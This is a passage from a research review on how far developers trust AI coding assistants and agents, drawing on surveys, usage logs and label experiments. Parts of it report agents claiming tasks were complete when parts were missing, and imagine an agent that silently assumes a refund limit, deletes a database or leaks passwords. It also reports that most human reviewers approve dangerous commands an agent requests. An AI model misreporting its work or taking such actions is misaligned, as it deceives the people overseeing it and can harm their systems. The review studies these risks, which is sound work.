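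Bappy's study, with 14 participants, is far too small to estimate how common a behavior is among developers. Two participants (14%) caught an unstated security problem, but even if the 14 had been a random sample of developers, the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 43%. The finding that experience did not predict who caught the problems is also weak, because with only two successes, the study would probably have missed even a large advantage for experienced developers.

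The number of people who mention a factor also does not show how strongly it affects them. All 17 might say they like explanations, which raise their trust a little, while only one mentions a leaked password that ended his trust permanently. Choudhuri and colleagues later turned PICSE into a questionnaire and used a larger survey to estimate how strongly its factors are associated with trust. To find out whether a factor causes trust, researchers have to change it for some developers but not others.

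## What surveys show about how many developers trust AI and why

The most quoted figures on how many developers trust AI come from Stack Overflow's annual survey, which tens of thousands of people answer. According to the company, trust fell sharply in 2025 and soared in 2026. Both claims are doubtful, because Stack Overflow apparently changed whom it surveyed in 2025, and it changed the question in 2026.

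### The fall in 2025

In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 43% of respondents trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work (2.7% highly, 40.3% somewhat), 30% distrusted it (22.5% somewhat, 7.9% highly), and 26.6% neither trusted nor distrusted it. When Stack Overflow repeated the question in its *Developer Survey 2025*, trust had apparently fallen to 33% (3.1% highly, 29.6% somewhat) and distrust had risen to 46% (26.1% somewhat, 19.6% highly).

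The drop in trust between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys may reflect a change in who answered the question. In 2024, about 37,600 people said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question about trust, so Stack Overflow probably asked only AI users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, even though 21.5% of respondents did not use AI. People who avoid AI tools probably trust them less than users do, so including them would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

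The last column of this table shows how large the effect could be if every non-user in 2025 chose one of the two "distrust" answers. It leaves those non-users out.

| | 2024, AI users | 2025, everyone | 2025, AI users, if every non-user distrusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43.0% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 26.6% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Distrust | 30.4% | 45.7% | 30.8% |

Under this assumption, AI users' answers hardly changed between the two years. The assumption is extreme, though, since some non-users planned to start using AI soon and others were surely neutral. Trust among users in 2025 was probably between 33% and 42%, so it may have fallen by between one and ten points.

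The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, but these figures also seem to cover different groups. In 2024 the number of answers matches the number of people who used AI or planned to, while in 2025 nearly everyone answered. If everyone with a favourable view in 2025 used AI or planned to, the share within that group was 71%, close to the 2024 figure.

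Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that trust in AI among people learning to code fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. It offers a different explanation for part of the change, noting that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. But the 2024 survey already had one, and 23.4% of learners chose it.

### Why the figure for 2025 is 29%, 31% or 33%

The correct share of all respondents who trusted AI in 2025 is 33%, the sum of the two "trust" answers. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) instead reports a fall "from 40% in previous years to just 29% this year". Those figures are most likely the shares who chose "somewhat trust", 40.3% and 29.6%, with the decimals cut off. If so, the comparison leaves out the people who trusted AI most. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33% without explaining the difference.

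When Stack Overflow announced the 2026 results, it gave the 2025 figure as 31%, and the origin of that number is less clear. It may come from developers with more than ten years' experience, 31.1% of whom trusted AI in 2025. Stack Overflow may also have confused trust with distrust, because its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share who distrusted AI in 2024.

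### The rise in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The new question covered AI agents as well as tools, and no longer mentioned accuracy. The answers changed even more. Respondents now chose the circumstances in which they trusted AI, rather than how much they trusted it:

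| Answer in 2026 | Share | Counted in the 87%? |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% | Yes |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% | Yes |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% | Yes |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% | No |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% | Yes |
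| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% | No |

The 87% includes people who trust AI only under narrow conditions. A developer who checks every line of AI code because it is often wrong might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Stack Overflow would count her as having gained trust, although her opinion hadn't changed. The 87% therefore can't be compared with any 2025 figure.

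The group of respondents may also have changed again. Only 74 people chose the answer meant for those who were unsure or didn't use AI, so either Stack Overflow asked very few non-users or the non-users picked another answer.

In 2026, 48% of the 14,304 respondents said they trust AI only for tasks that are easy to verify, and about one in 15 said they trust it for important decisions. Stack Overflow describes the 48% as trusting AI only for tasks that are both low-risk and easy to verify, but low risk was a separate answer. Respondents could give only one answer, so 48% is a minimum for the share who care about easy verification, since some who chose "low-risk work tasks only" may care about it just as much.

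The question about favourable views changed less. Between 2025 and 2026 the favourable share rose only slightly, from 60% to 62%, as did the unfavourable share, from 20% to 22%. The share answering "Very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%, but Stack Overflow had also renamed the next option from "Favorable" to "Somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose the top option instead.

### How people can distrust a tool they use every day

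DeBellis and Storer (2024), in *DORA Report Preview*, report survey results from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery. They found that 24% of respondents trusted the quality of AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal". Stack Overflow's figure for the same year was 43%, but it included people who only "somewhat" trusted AI; 3% "highly" trusted it. Estimates of how many developers trusted AI in 2024 therefore depend on the level of trust counted.

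Most of DORA's respondents nevertheless relied on AI to some extent for writing, explaining, documenting and optimising code. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

Many developers use AI even though they distrust its output. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 programmers by the developers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents were in both groups. The same calculation for Stack Overflow's 2025 survey gives at least 24%.

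A developer can distrust an assistant's accuracy and still have good reason to use it every day. Suppose the developer of the online shop needs 20 minutes to write a function, or five minutes to ask an assistant for it and check the answer. If the answer is wrong, she writes the function herself. On average she saves time as long as the assistant is right more than a quarter of the time, so one that is right only 40% of the time would still save her time. But if asking and checking takes 15 minutes, the assistant has to be right more than three-quarters of the time. The calculation also assumes that she catches every error, which the experiments with generated tests give reason to doubt.

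Developers' answers about where they use AI fit this explanation. In 2026, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where a mistake can reach customers before anyone notices. The most common complaint in 2025 was also about checking. Two-thirds of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time.

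Some developers may also use a tool they distrust because their employer requires it or because they worry about falling behind, but the survey answers can't show how often.

### Which opinions go with trust

Choudhuri and colleagues studied why some developers trust generative AI more than others. They published their statistical model in one paper and extended the analysis in a second, but both use the same survey, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. GitHub and Microsoft sent the survey to team leads in February and March 2024 and asked them to pass it on. Choudhuri and colleagues kept 238 of the 343 responses. The rest were incomplete, failed attention checks, followed a fixed pattern or, in one case, came from someone with less than a year's experience.

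They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers first draw a diagram with arrows from supposed influences to supposed results. They measure most items in the diagram with several survey questions each, because no single question captures something like trust well. Software then estimates the strength of each arrow while holding constant the other influences on the same result. It repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the answers to show how uncertain each estimate is.

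The supposed influences came from the PICSE interviews, but the five PICSE categories fitted the answers badly. Choudhuri and colleagues regrouped the questions into four factors, which kept 10 of the 17 items:

- **System and output quality:** presentation, security practices, consistent accuracy, performance and a match with the developer's style.
- **Functional value:** clear advantages for the developer's work and educational value.
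- **Ease of use:** how easy the tool is to use and to fit into existing work.
- **Goal maintenance:** whether the tool keeps to what the developer is trying to achieve.

The strengths below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If two developers are alike in everything else in the model, but one rates quality one standard deviation higher, the model predicts her trust will be 0.60 standard deviations higher.

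| Arrow | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality → trust | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.77 |
| Goal maintenance → trust | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Functional value → trust | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Ease of use → trust | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| Trust → intention to use | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Enjoyment of technology → intention | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Tolerance of risk → intention | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
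| Confidence with computers → intention | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Intention → reported use | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.67 |

Quality has by far the strongest link to trust. Functional value's link could be close to zero, and neither ease of use nor years of experience has a clear link. Multiplying the path coefficients from trust to intention and from intention to use gives an indirect link of 0.28 between trust and use, so even if the model is right, developers with very different levels of trust may report fairly similar use.

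The survey answers show that these factors are correlated with trust, which does not establish Choudhuri and colleagues' claim that they "significantly influence" it. Developers who already trust a tool may rate its quality more generously. Someone who writes standard web pages may get better results than someone who writes device drivers, and so give higher ratings for quality, value and trust. The researchers chose the direction of each effect before the software estimated its strength. A model in which trust affects perceived quality might fit the data just as well.

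Some of the link between quality and trust may also come from similarly worded questions. The trust scale includes items on whether the tool works well and whether its outputs are predictable, while the quality factor includes accuracy and consistency. A standard statistical check suggested that respondents distinguished the two, but answers to such similar questions would be expected to correlate highly.

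Choudhuri and colleagues dropped questions about support for checking output from their model because the answers did not group well with the others, not because they found that such support has no effect on trust. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, easy checking was the most popular condition for trusting AI.

The second paper also compares how strongly each factor is linked to trust and intentions with how well developers think current tools perform on it. Developers rated both quality and goal maintenance as falling short, so the paper recommends that designers improve these first. Improving them is sensible for other reasons, but whether it would raise trust depends on whether the links are causal.

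### What would make developers trust an automated repair

Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2022), asked more than 100 software practitioners what would help them trust patches from automated program repair. The answers supported letting developers give the tool extra information, which can help it generate and rank patches, but respondents did not seem to want much interaction with it. For instance, the shop's developer might be willing to supply a test for a refund on day 30, but not to answer a series of questions about each candidate patch.

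The researchers then tested existing repair tools against respondents' stated preferences. The tools could not produce high-quality patches among their first ten suggestions within an hour, so developers who distrusted them in 2022 may have judged them accurately. The tools relied on test suites and predate today's coding agents, so the performance finding is out of date. Developers' reluctance to spend time helping a tool may have lasted longer. People can also be wrong about what would change their minds, and a survey cannot test that.

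### The same developers six months later

Stack Overflow surveys different people each year, so the average can change even if nobody's opinion does. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* followed the same engineers over time. Of 158 eligible respondents in October 2024, 95 also gave eligible responses in April 2025. Its evidence on trust comes from their ranked concerns and written answers, not from a trust scale.

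Quality was the most common main concern both times, but its share fell from 44% to 36%. Maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later, rose from 3% to 19% and was the only concern whose ranking clearly changed. Perhaps participants had become more confident that AI code would work today and more aware of problems it could cause later. If so, a single trust score would have hidden these changes because they affect trust in opposite directions.

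In their written answers, participants described both rising and falling trust. One recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. One participant had also begun to trust colleagues less, doubting that developers who used AI heavily knew exactly what their code did.

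Participants' opinion of their own productivity was much more stable. The share who said AI had improved it was 84% both times, and 77% of participants gave the same rating twice. But over the same period, the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%.

However, 82% of the participants who answered twice had changed their combination of tools, so a change in trust could reflect a better assistant rather than more experience with the old one. The study also excluded people who weren't using AI assistants. Anyone who had stopped using them out of distrust would be missing from the results, which makes the remaining group look more satisfied.

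### Who runs these surveys and who answers them

Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in how people read its results. It licenses its collection of human-written answers to AI companies and sells businesses a product that supplies their AI systems with trusted information. In the 2025 press release, its chief executive presented the company as "a trusted human intelligence layer". The survey asked when people would still want help from another person if AI could do most coding, and 75% ticked "When I don't trust AI's answers". The release reported this as three-quarters of users not trusting AI answers, but even someone who trusts nearly all of AI's answers could tick that box.

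In 2026 Stack Overflow reported that 93% of respondents consider source attribution important for AI answers. That figure includes the 14% who called it only "somewhat important." Stack Overflow is itself one of the sources that would be credited.

Companies that sell code-checking tools also publish surveys, and they benefit if managers believe that developers distrust AI code and fail to check it. Google, Microsoft and GitHub have the opposite interest because they sell AI assistants. For all these surveys, the full list of answers is better evidence than the headline. The easiest way to produce an alarming headline is to count every answer short of complete trust as distrust. Stack Overflow's 2025 data, counted this way, would support the headline that 97% of developers don't highly trust AI.

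Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample either. As Our World in Data points out, people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions now that they had AI. The survey would be especially likely to miss developers who trust AI enough to have stopped visiting altogether. It has also shrunk, from about 65,000 responses in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the question about trust.

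With 14,304 answers, chance would rarely move the 48% by more than one percentage point. Differences in who responds can move it much more. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If 10% of all respondents had come from India instead of from a country with Germany's level of trust, the overall share who trusted AI would have been about three points higher without anybody changing their mind.

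The smaller studies have narrower samples. Choudhuri's respondents worked for the companies that make and sell GitHub Copilot and received the survey through their team leads, so some may have hesitated to criticise the product. In the six-month study, 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, and the researchers recruited largely through their professional networks. All these surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own work, which researchers can check only against recorded behaviour.

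## What usage records show about trust in assistants and agents

Editors and coding agents can log what developers do. These records cover far more people than interviews do and don't depend on anyone's memory. They rarely include the reason for an action, so researchers must infer trust or distrust from events that have other explanations.

| Recorded event | What it may show | Another explanation |
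|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts a suggestion | She expects it to be right | She plans to rewrite it |
| She leaves the accepted code unedited | She has checked it and is satisfied | She hasn't read it |
| She runs her code less often | She expects it to work | The program reloads by itself after each change |
| She approves an agent's command at once | She knows the command is safe | She approves every request |
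| She interrupts the agent | She has noticed a mistake | She already has what she needed |

### Code completion at Google

For *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (2024), Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues interviewed 12 Google developers about what shaped their trust in AI tools. They then looked for the same influences in the logs of Google's internal completion service, using a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers. They used acceptance of a suggestion as a proxy for trust, although deadlines and the task also affect acceptance.

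Their statistical model estimates an odds ratio for each factor while holding the other recorded factors constant. The odds are the chance that a developer accepts a suggestion divided by the chance that she doesn't. The last column below converts each ratio into an acceptance rate, starting from 30%. The 30% is only illustrative, but it is close to the rate that *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports for a similar service from JetBrains, which makes programming software.

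| Difference | Odds ratio | Acceptance rate, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has Google's style certification in the language | 1.31 | 36% |
| The model's quality score is one standard deviation higher | 1.23 | 35% |
| The suggestion is part of a large change rather than a small one | 1.15 | 33% |
| She wrote over 25% of her recent code in the language, rather than 10–25% | 1.04 | 31% |
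| She wrote none of her recent code in the language | 0.91 | 28% |
| The suggestion is in a test file | 0.79 | 25% |
| The suggestion is among the shortest or longest third | 0.78 | 25% |

The "quality score" is the model's own prediction of whether the developer will accept the suggestion, so the result for quality shows only that these predictions are partly right. Even when the model's confidence was extremely high, developers accepted only half the suggestions.

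The certification result fits what the interviewees said. One couldn't evaluate suggestions in C++ and so had little trust in them. But the model learned from code that follows Google's style rules, so its suggestions may look more like what certified developers would have written anyway.

The usage records gave less support to other answers from the interviews. Developers said familiarity with the tool mattered a great deal, but having seen about 100 more suggestions raised the odds of acceptance by only 2%. They also said they trusted AI less with critical work, but the official priority of a task made no clear difference. However, priority is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake would do, since an error in a routine change to refund code can cost a business money.

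An older study of GitHub Copilot, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), tracked what happened to suggestions after developers accepted them, which Brown and colleagues did not do. Its 2,047 users accepted an average of 504 suggestions each. About 65% of these were unchanged after 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 48% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged. Most of the editing therefore began within 30 seconds, which suggests that developers often accepted code they already intended to adjust. A sudden loss of trust would more likely appear later, after they had run the code.

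### Running code less often

Running code is one of the main ways to check it, so developers who trust an assistant more might run their code less. *Beyond Acceptance Rates* (Schrijver, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined over 40 million actions by 26,000 users of 13 JetBrains programs for writing and running code. It compared people who used JetBrains's AI Assistant, a smaller completion model or other AI tools with people who appeared to use none.

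Across all the programs, assisted users ran their code less often per hour than unassisted users. The difference was largest in PyCharm Professional, a program for Python, where unassisted users ran code about 11 times an hour and assisted users 7 to 7.5 times. In IntelliJ Ultimate, mainly for Java, users of AI Assistant ran code about 20% less often, but people who combined the smaller model with a larger one ran it 10–20% more often. In WebStorm, for web development, assisted users ran code at least as often as unassisted users, and in RustRover the two groups hardly differed.

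Assisted users also had longer sessions and typed more per hour, so their hourly rate of checks could fall even if they checked no less. For example, if a developer runs her code 11 times in a 60-minute session, and later 11 times in a 90-minute session in which she writes more, her rate drops from 11 runs per hour to 7.3, which would match the difference in PyCharm.

The count also mixes tests with ordinary runs, and it misses web developers who check their changes in a browser that updates automatically. People chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Schrijver therefore presents the decline as a reason for further research. The decline doesn't directly conflict with the screen recordings of Wu, Li and colleagues, in which people with AI devoted a larger share of their work to running code. That share is measured within a single 25-minute task, while the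 thesis counts runs per hour.

Later JetBrains records suggest that regular users correct a good deal of code. *Evolving with AI* (2026) followed 400 AI users and 400 non-users over two years. The number of deletions rose by about 102 a month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users. The deletions could reflect careful review or more code to tidy up. The AI group included only people who had used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, which excludes anyone who gave up on it.

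### How much developers delegate to agents

With a coding agent, trust may show in how much work a developer hands over and how closely she watches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

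| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The rows are compatible, even though automatic approval looks like more trust and interruption like less. A new user who sees a bad command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, so she has no need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when she sees the same command go wrong. Both users catch the mistake, but the log shows an interruption only for the experienced user.

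Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. This is plausible, but the figures are averages across users, so they don't show whether the people who approve automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Experienced users still let about ten turns in eleven run to the end, and The Decoder makes less of the same figures, reporting that these users "don't intervene much more often".

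Longer turns also give a user more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. Claude judged expertise from the transcripts, based on knowledge of the task rather than time spent with the tool. But if the turns of users experienced with the tool were longer to the same degree, interruptions per action would have fallen slightly, from 1% to 0.75%.

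Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. In 32% of interruptions, users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, because they had received enough help to continue on their own. Users may also let an agent work without interrupting because they expect it to ask when unsure. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

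Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that it includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. People who distrusted the agent had probably left long before, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from their departure. Some may also come from users eventually changing a default setting they had never liked.

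Data from Anthropic's staff are better evidence that people supervise an agent less as it improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect this pattern if the agent had earned their trust by performing better. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical users.

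Users also keep some decisions for themselves. In the 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude classified these decisions too. When describing a pilot that gave outside researchers access to its usage data, Anthropic acknowledged that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

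### Approving what an agent does

An agent's actions can do harm that doesn't show in its code. While writing a refund function, an agent may run a command that deletes a database or sends a password to an outside server, and the finished function will look the same as if it hadn't. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about checking both code and actions. Their survey has the weaknesses of other self-reports, but it covers attention, which logs cannot record.

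Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The shares for individual types are a better guide, because each respondent had seven chances to be counted in the 64%. Those shares ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. The survey had 105 respondents who said they read all or most of their agents' code with care. Of these, 61% often let some type of action through without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show changed lines beside the old ones, approved four types of action less readily, including destructive commands.

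Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who give agents more access run into more incidents, but the survey can't show whether developers heard of a problem before or after they began approving actions this way.

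Respondents also rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities. High autonomy was reported by 53% for testing and 34% for planning. Differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. This is weak evidence of what calibration research calls low specificity, meaning that some developers may trust agents widely and others hardly at all. The remaining 70% could include careful distinctions that individual developers make between activities, as well as measurement error.

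Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named risky commands as a reason. They may worry less about such commands, or their agents may rarely try them.

The sample is limited because Wu, Wermke and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. They discarded 251 responses from social media and referrals that were completed too quickly. They treat approval without close review as a habit that isn't necessarily a mistake, since a developer may have seen the same harmless command many times.

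### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues can review before they merge it. The share of an agent's pull requests that people merge is a convenient but incomplete measure of trust. Pull requests leave a public or company record, but *Programming by Chat* (2026) points out that such data capture the product and not the interaction that led to it.

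The merge rate depends heavily on whether developers discard bad changes before proposing them. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 60 are good. If a developer proposes all 100 and her colleagues merge only the good ones, the merge rate is 60%. If she first discards 35 of the bad ones, her colleagues merge 60 of 65, or 92%. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and the same 60 changes are merged.

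In the delegation survey, only 7% of respondents said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, and 57% said they paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex. That makes sense, because 55% found large changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

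Maintainers sometimes reject pull requests for reasons other than the quality of the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a study of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, where the reasons included unwanted features. For example, a maintainer of a shop's software can trust an agent to write a working discount calculator and still reject it because the shop doesn't offer discounts.

### Trust, fatigue or time pressure

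*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they checked the requests. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a developer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random and stops only about one bad request.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

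The drop from 17% to 5% suggests fatigue, but testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, which would produce some of the same pattern. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason for the failures, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests without checking them, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly.

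Users looked more closely at other requests, and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may be saving their attention for choices where their judgement matters, which would be a sensible way to supervise if something else stopped the dangerous commands. Plans are also easier to read than commands, and people can reject them over taste.

Half of the respondents in the delegation survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who felt pressure to keep up with others, or who found it demanding to watch agents while doing something else, tended to agree more, but these links were weak. One respondent said the AI added more work than it solved, but "we are very pressured to use it."

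The explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | When developers should check less | When they should check more again |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | After the agent has done well on similar work | After it fails, or on unfamiliar work |
| Fatigue | After many requests in one session | After a break |
| Time pressure | Near a deadline, whatever the agent's record | Once the deadline has passed |

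An experiment could separate the effects of the agent's earlier reliability, the number of requests and the time allowed by varying each independently and planting bad requests at random points. Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose testing whether people review less closely as requests accumulate, and whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions.

Ordinary usage records are becoming less suitable for measuring trust. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used the automated check unless the user had chosen another setting, so a record of automatic approval after that date may show only that the user did not change the default.

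### When the agent leaves something out

Developers who have not watched an agent work often start from its final report, which can be wrong. In the delegation survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had to find omissions by reading or running the code.

Such omissions also distort the usage records. Suppose an agent cannot open the file with the shop's refund policy, assumes a limit of 30 days and reports that the function is finished without mentioning the assumption. The developer has no reason to interrupt, so she thanks the agent and merges the change. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions counts passing tests, saved changes and a user's explicit confirmation as evidence of success, so this session could count as a success even if the real limit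 is 14 days.

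## Experiments that change the stated author of the code

A developer who checks an agent's pull request more closely than a colleague's may distrust the agent, or she may have learned that its code is worse. Usage records can't separate these explanations, because agents and people don't write the same code. Researchers can separate them with an experiment in which every reader sees the same code, labeled as a person's work for a random half of the readers and as a machine's for the rest. They then compare the two groups' ratings, decisions or reading times. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the label caused it.

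Some researchers instead show participants human-written code and machine-generated code, each correctly labeled. This is closer to everyday work, but any difference in how participants judge the two could come from the code rather than the label.

Readers don't know that the code is identical, so the effect of a label is a mistake only if it doesn't match how reliable the sources really are. Researchers often call the effect a bias anyway. Suppose 10% of the changes that people make to the online shop's code contain a defect, and 20% of an agent's changes do. A reviewer catches 70% of defects and never objects to sound code. After a change passes her review, the chance that it has a defect is about 3% if a colleague wrote it and 7% if the agent did. She is right to be less confident in the agent's change, even if the two are identical.

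### How a label can act as a shortcut

Psychologists who study trust in code often use the heuristic-systematic model, which *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) applies to repairs. Heuristic processing means judging by a rule of thumb, for example that a respected colleague's code is probably fine. It is faster but less accurate than systematic processing, which means working through the code itself. According to the model's sufficiency principle, people stop reading once they are as confident as they want to be.

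A source label can change how much a developer reads before she is sure enough of the code. Suppose she wants to be 95% sure a refund function is correct. If a colleague's name on it makes her 90% sure before she reads it, she will soon stop reading. If the code is labeled as machine-written, she might start at 70%, or want to be 99% sure, and then she has to read more carefully.

But a label that makes people distrust code can also make them examine it less. Alarcon and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which programmers trusted code less, and decided faster, when it was hard to read or came from a less reputable source. When badly organised code came from a reputable source, the programmers spent longer on it and judged it more accurately. Distrust can therefore lead to a careful reading or a quick rejection, and the model doesn't clearly predict which.

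### GenProg's repairs and Bill's

GenProg is a research tool that automatically repairs faulty programs. It inserts, deletes and replaces lines, using code from elsewhere in the same program, until the tests pass. In 2019, Ryan and colleagues tested how programmers reacted to its repairs.

Researchers showed 24 student programmers five successful GenProg repairs, with the test results before and after each one. Half the students believed that GenProg had made the repairs, and half believed that a programmer called Bill had. Students who credited GenProg rated the repairs' trustworthiness at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.44 among those who credited Bill. The researchers had expected students to prefer Bill's work. The stated author had no clear effect on how long students looked at the repairs or whether they would use them.

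Ryan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 24 professionals, who gave the repairs similar ratings under both labels. In both groups, participants also rated how willing they were to trust the repairer with important work, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Before seeing the repairs | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Students told "Bill" | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Students told "GenProg" | 2.76 | 2.88 |
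| Professionals told "Bill" | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| Professionals told "GenProg" | 2.73 | 2.46 |

Trust in Bill fell sharply while trust in GenProg barely changed, probably because GenProg's repairs look strange. Readers expect a programmer to write code that other people can follow, but they have no firm expectations of how a repair tool will work. Some participants may also have doubted that Bill existed.

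Alarcon and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Ryan's, objected that the human in this experiment had not written any of the code. They gave 51 programmers either real human repairs credited to Bill or real GenProg repairs credited to GenProg, and the preference reversed. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the human repairs at 5.02 out of 7 on average, and GenProg's at 3.95. They would have used about 76% of the human repairs and 41% of GenProg's.

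The paper describes this as bias against automated repair, but the code and the label changed together. Participants' written remarks suggest that the code mattered more. They made 90 negative remarks about the performance of GenProg's repairs and 42 about the performance of the human ones. They also made 81 remarks about how hard GenProg's repairs were to understand and 53 about the human ones. Negative remarks about the repairer's reputation were rare, with 9 about GenProg and 13 about Bill. The label probably had some influence, since Alarcon and colleagues report that people trusted Bill more before they saw any code. But Bill had been introduced as an experienced programmer, and it is reasonable to prefer an experienced programmer to an unfamiliar research tool.

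### Where reviewers look

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had ten students each review six real bug fixes to a Java charting program, two from repair tools and four from people. For each student, the researchers credited three randomly chosen fixes to a tool and the other three to an invented programmer, regardless of their true source.

Students accepted 60% of the fixes with the machine label and 52% of those with the human label. With about 30 decisions per label, that difference could easily be due to chance. They spent almost the same time on fixes with either label, a little under six minutes each.

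Eye tracking showed that students looked more at the changed class and its methods when the code was labeled as human-written, and more at the tests when it was labeled as machine-written. This fits the idea that a label directs attention, but the evidence is weak. The paper's main test statistic (F = 2.149, with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom) is too small for the reported significance, so either the number is a misprint or the result is weaker than reported.

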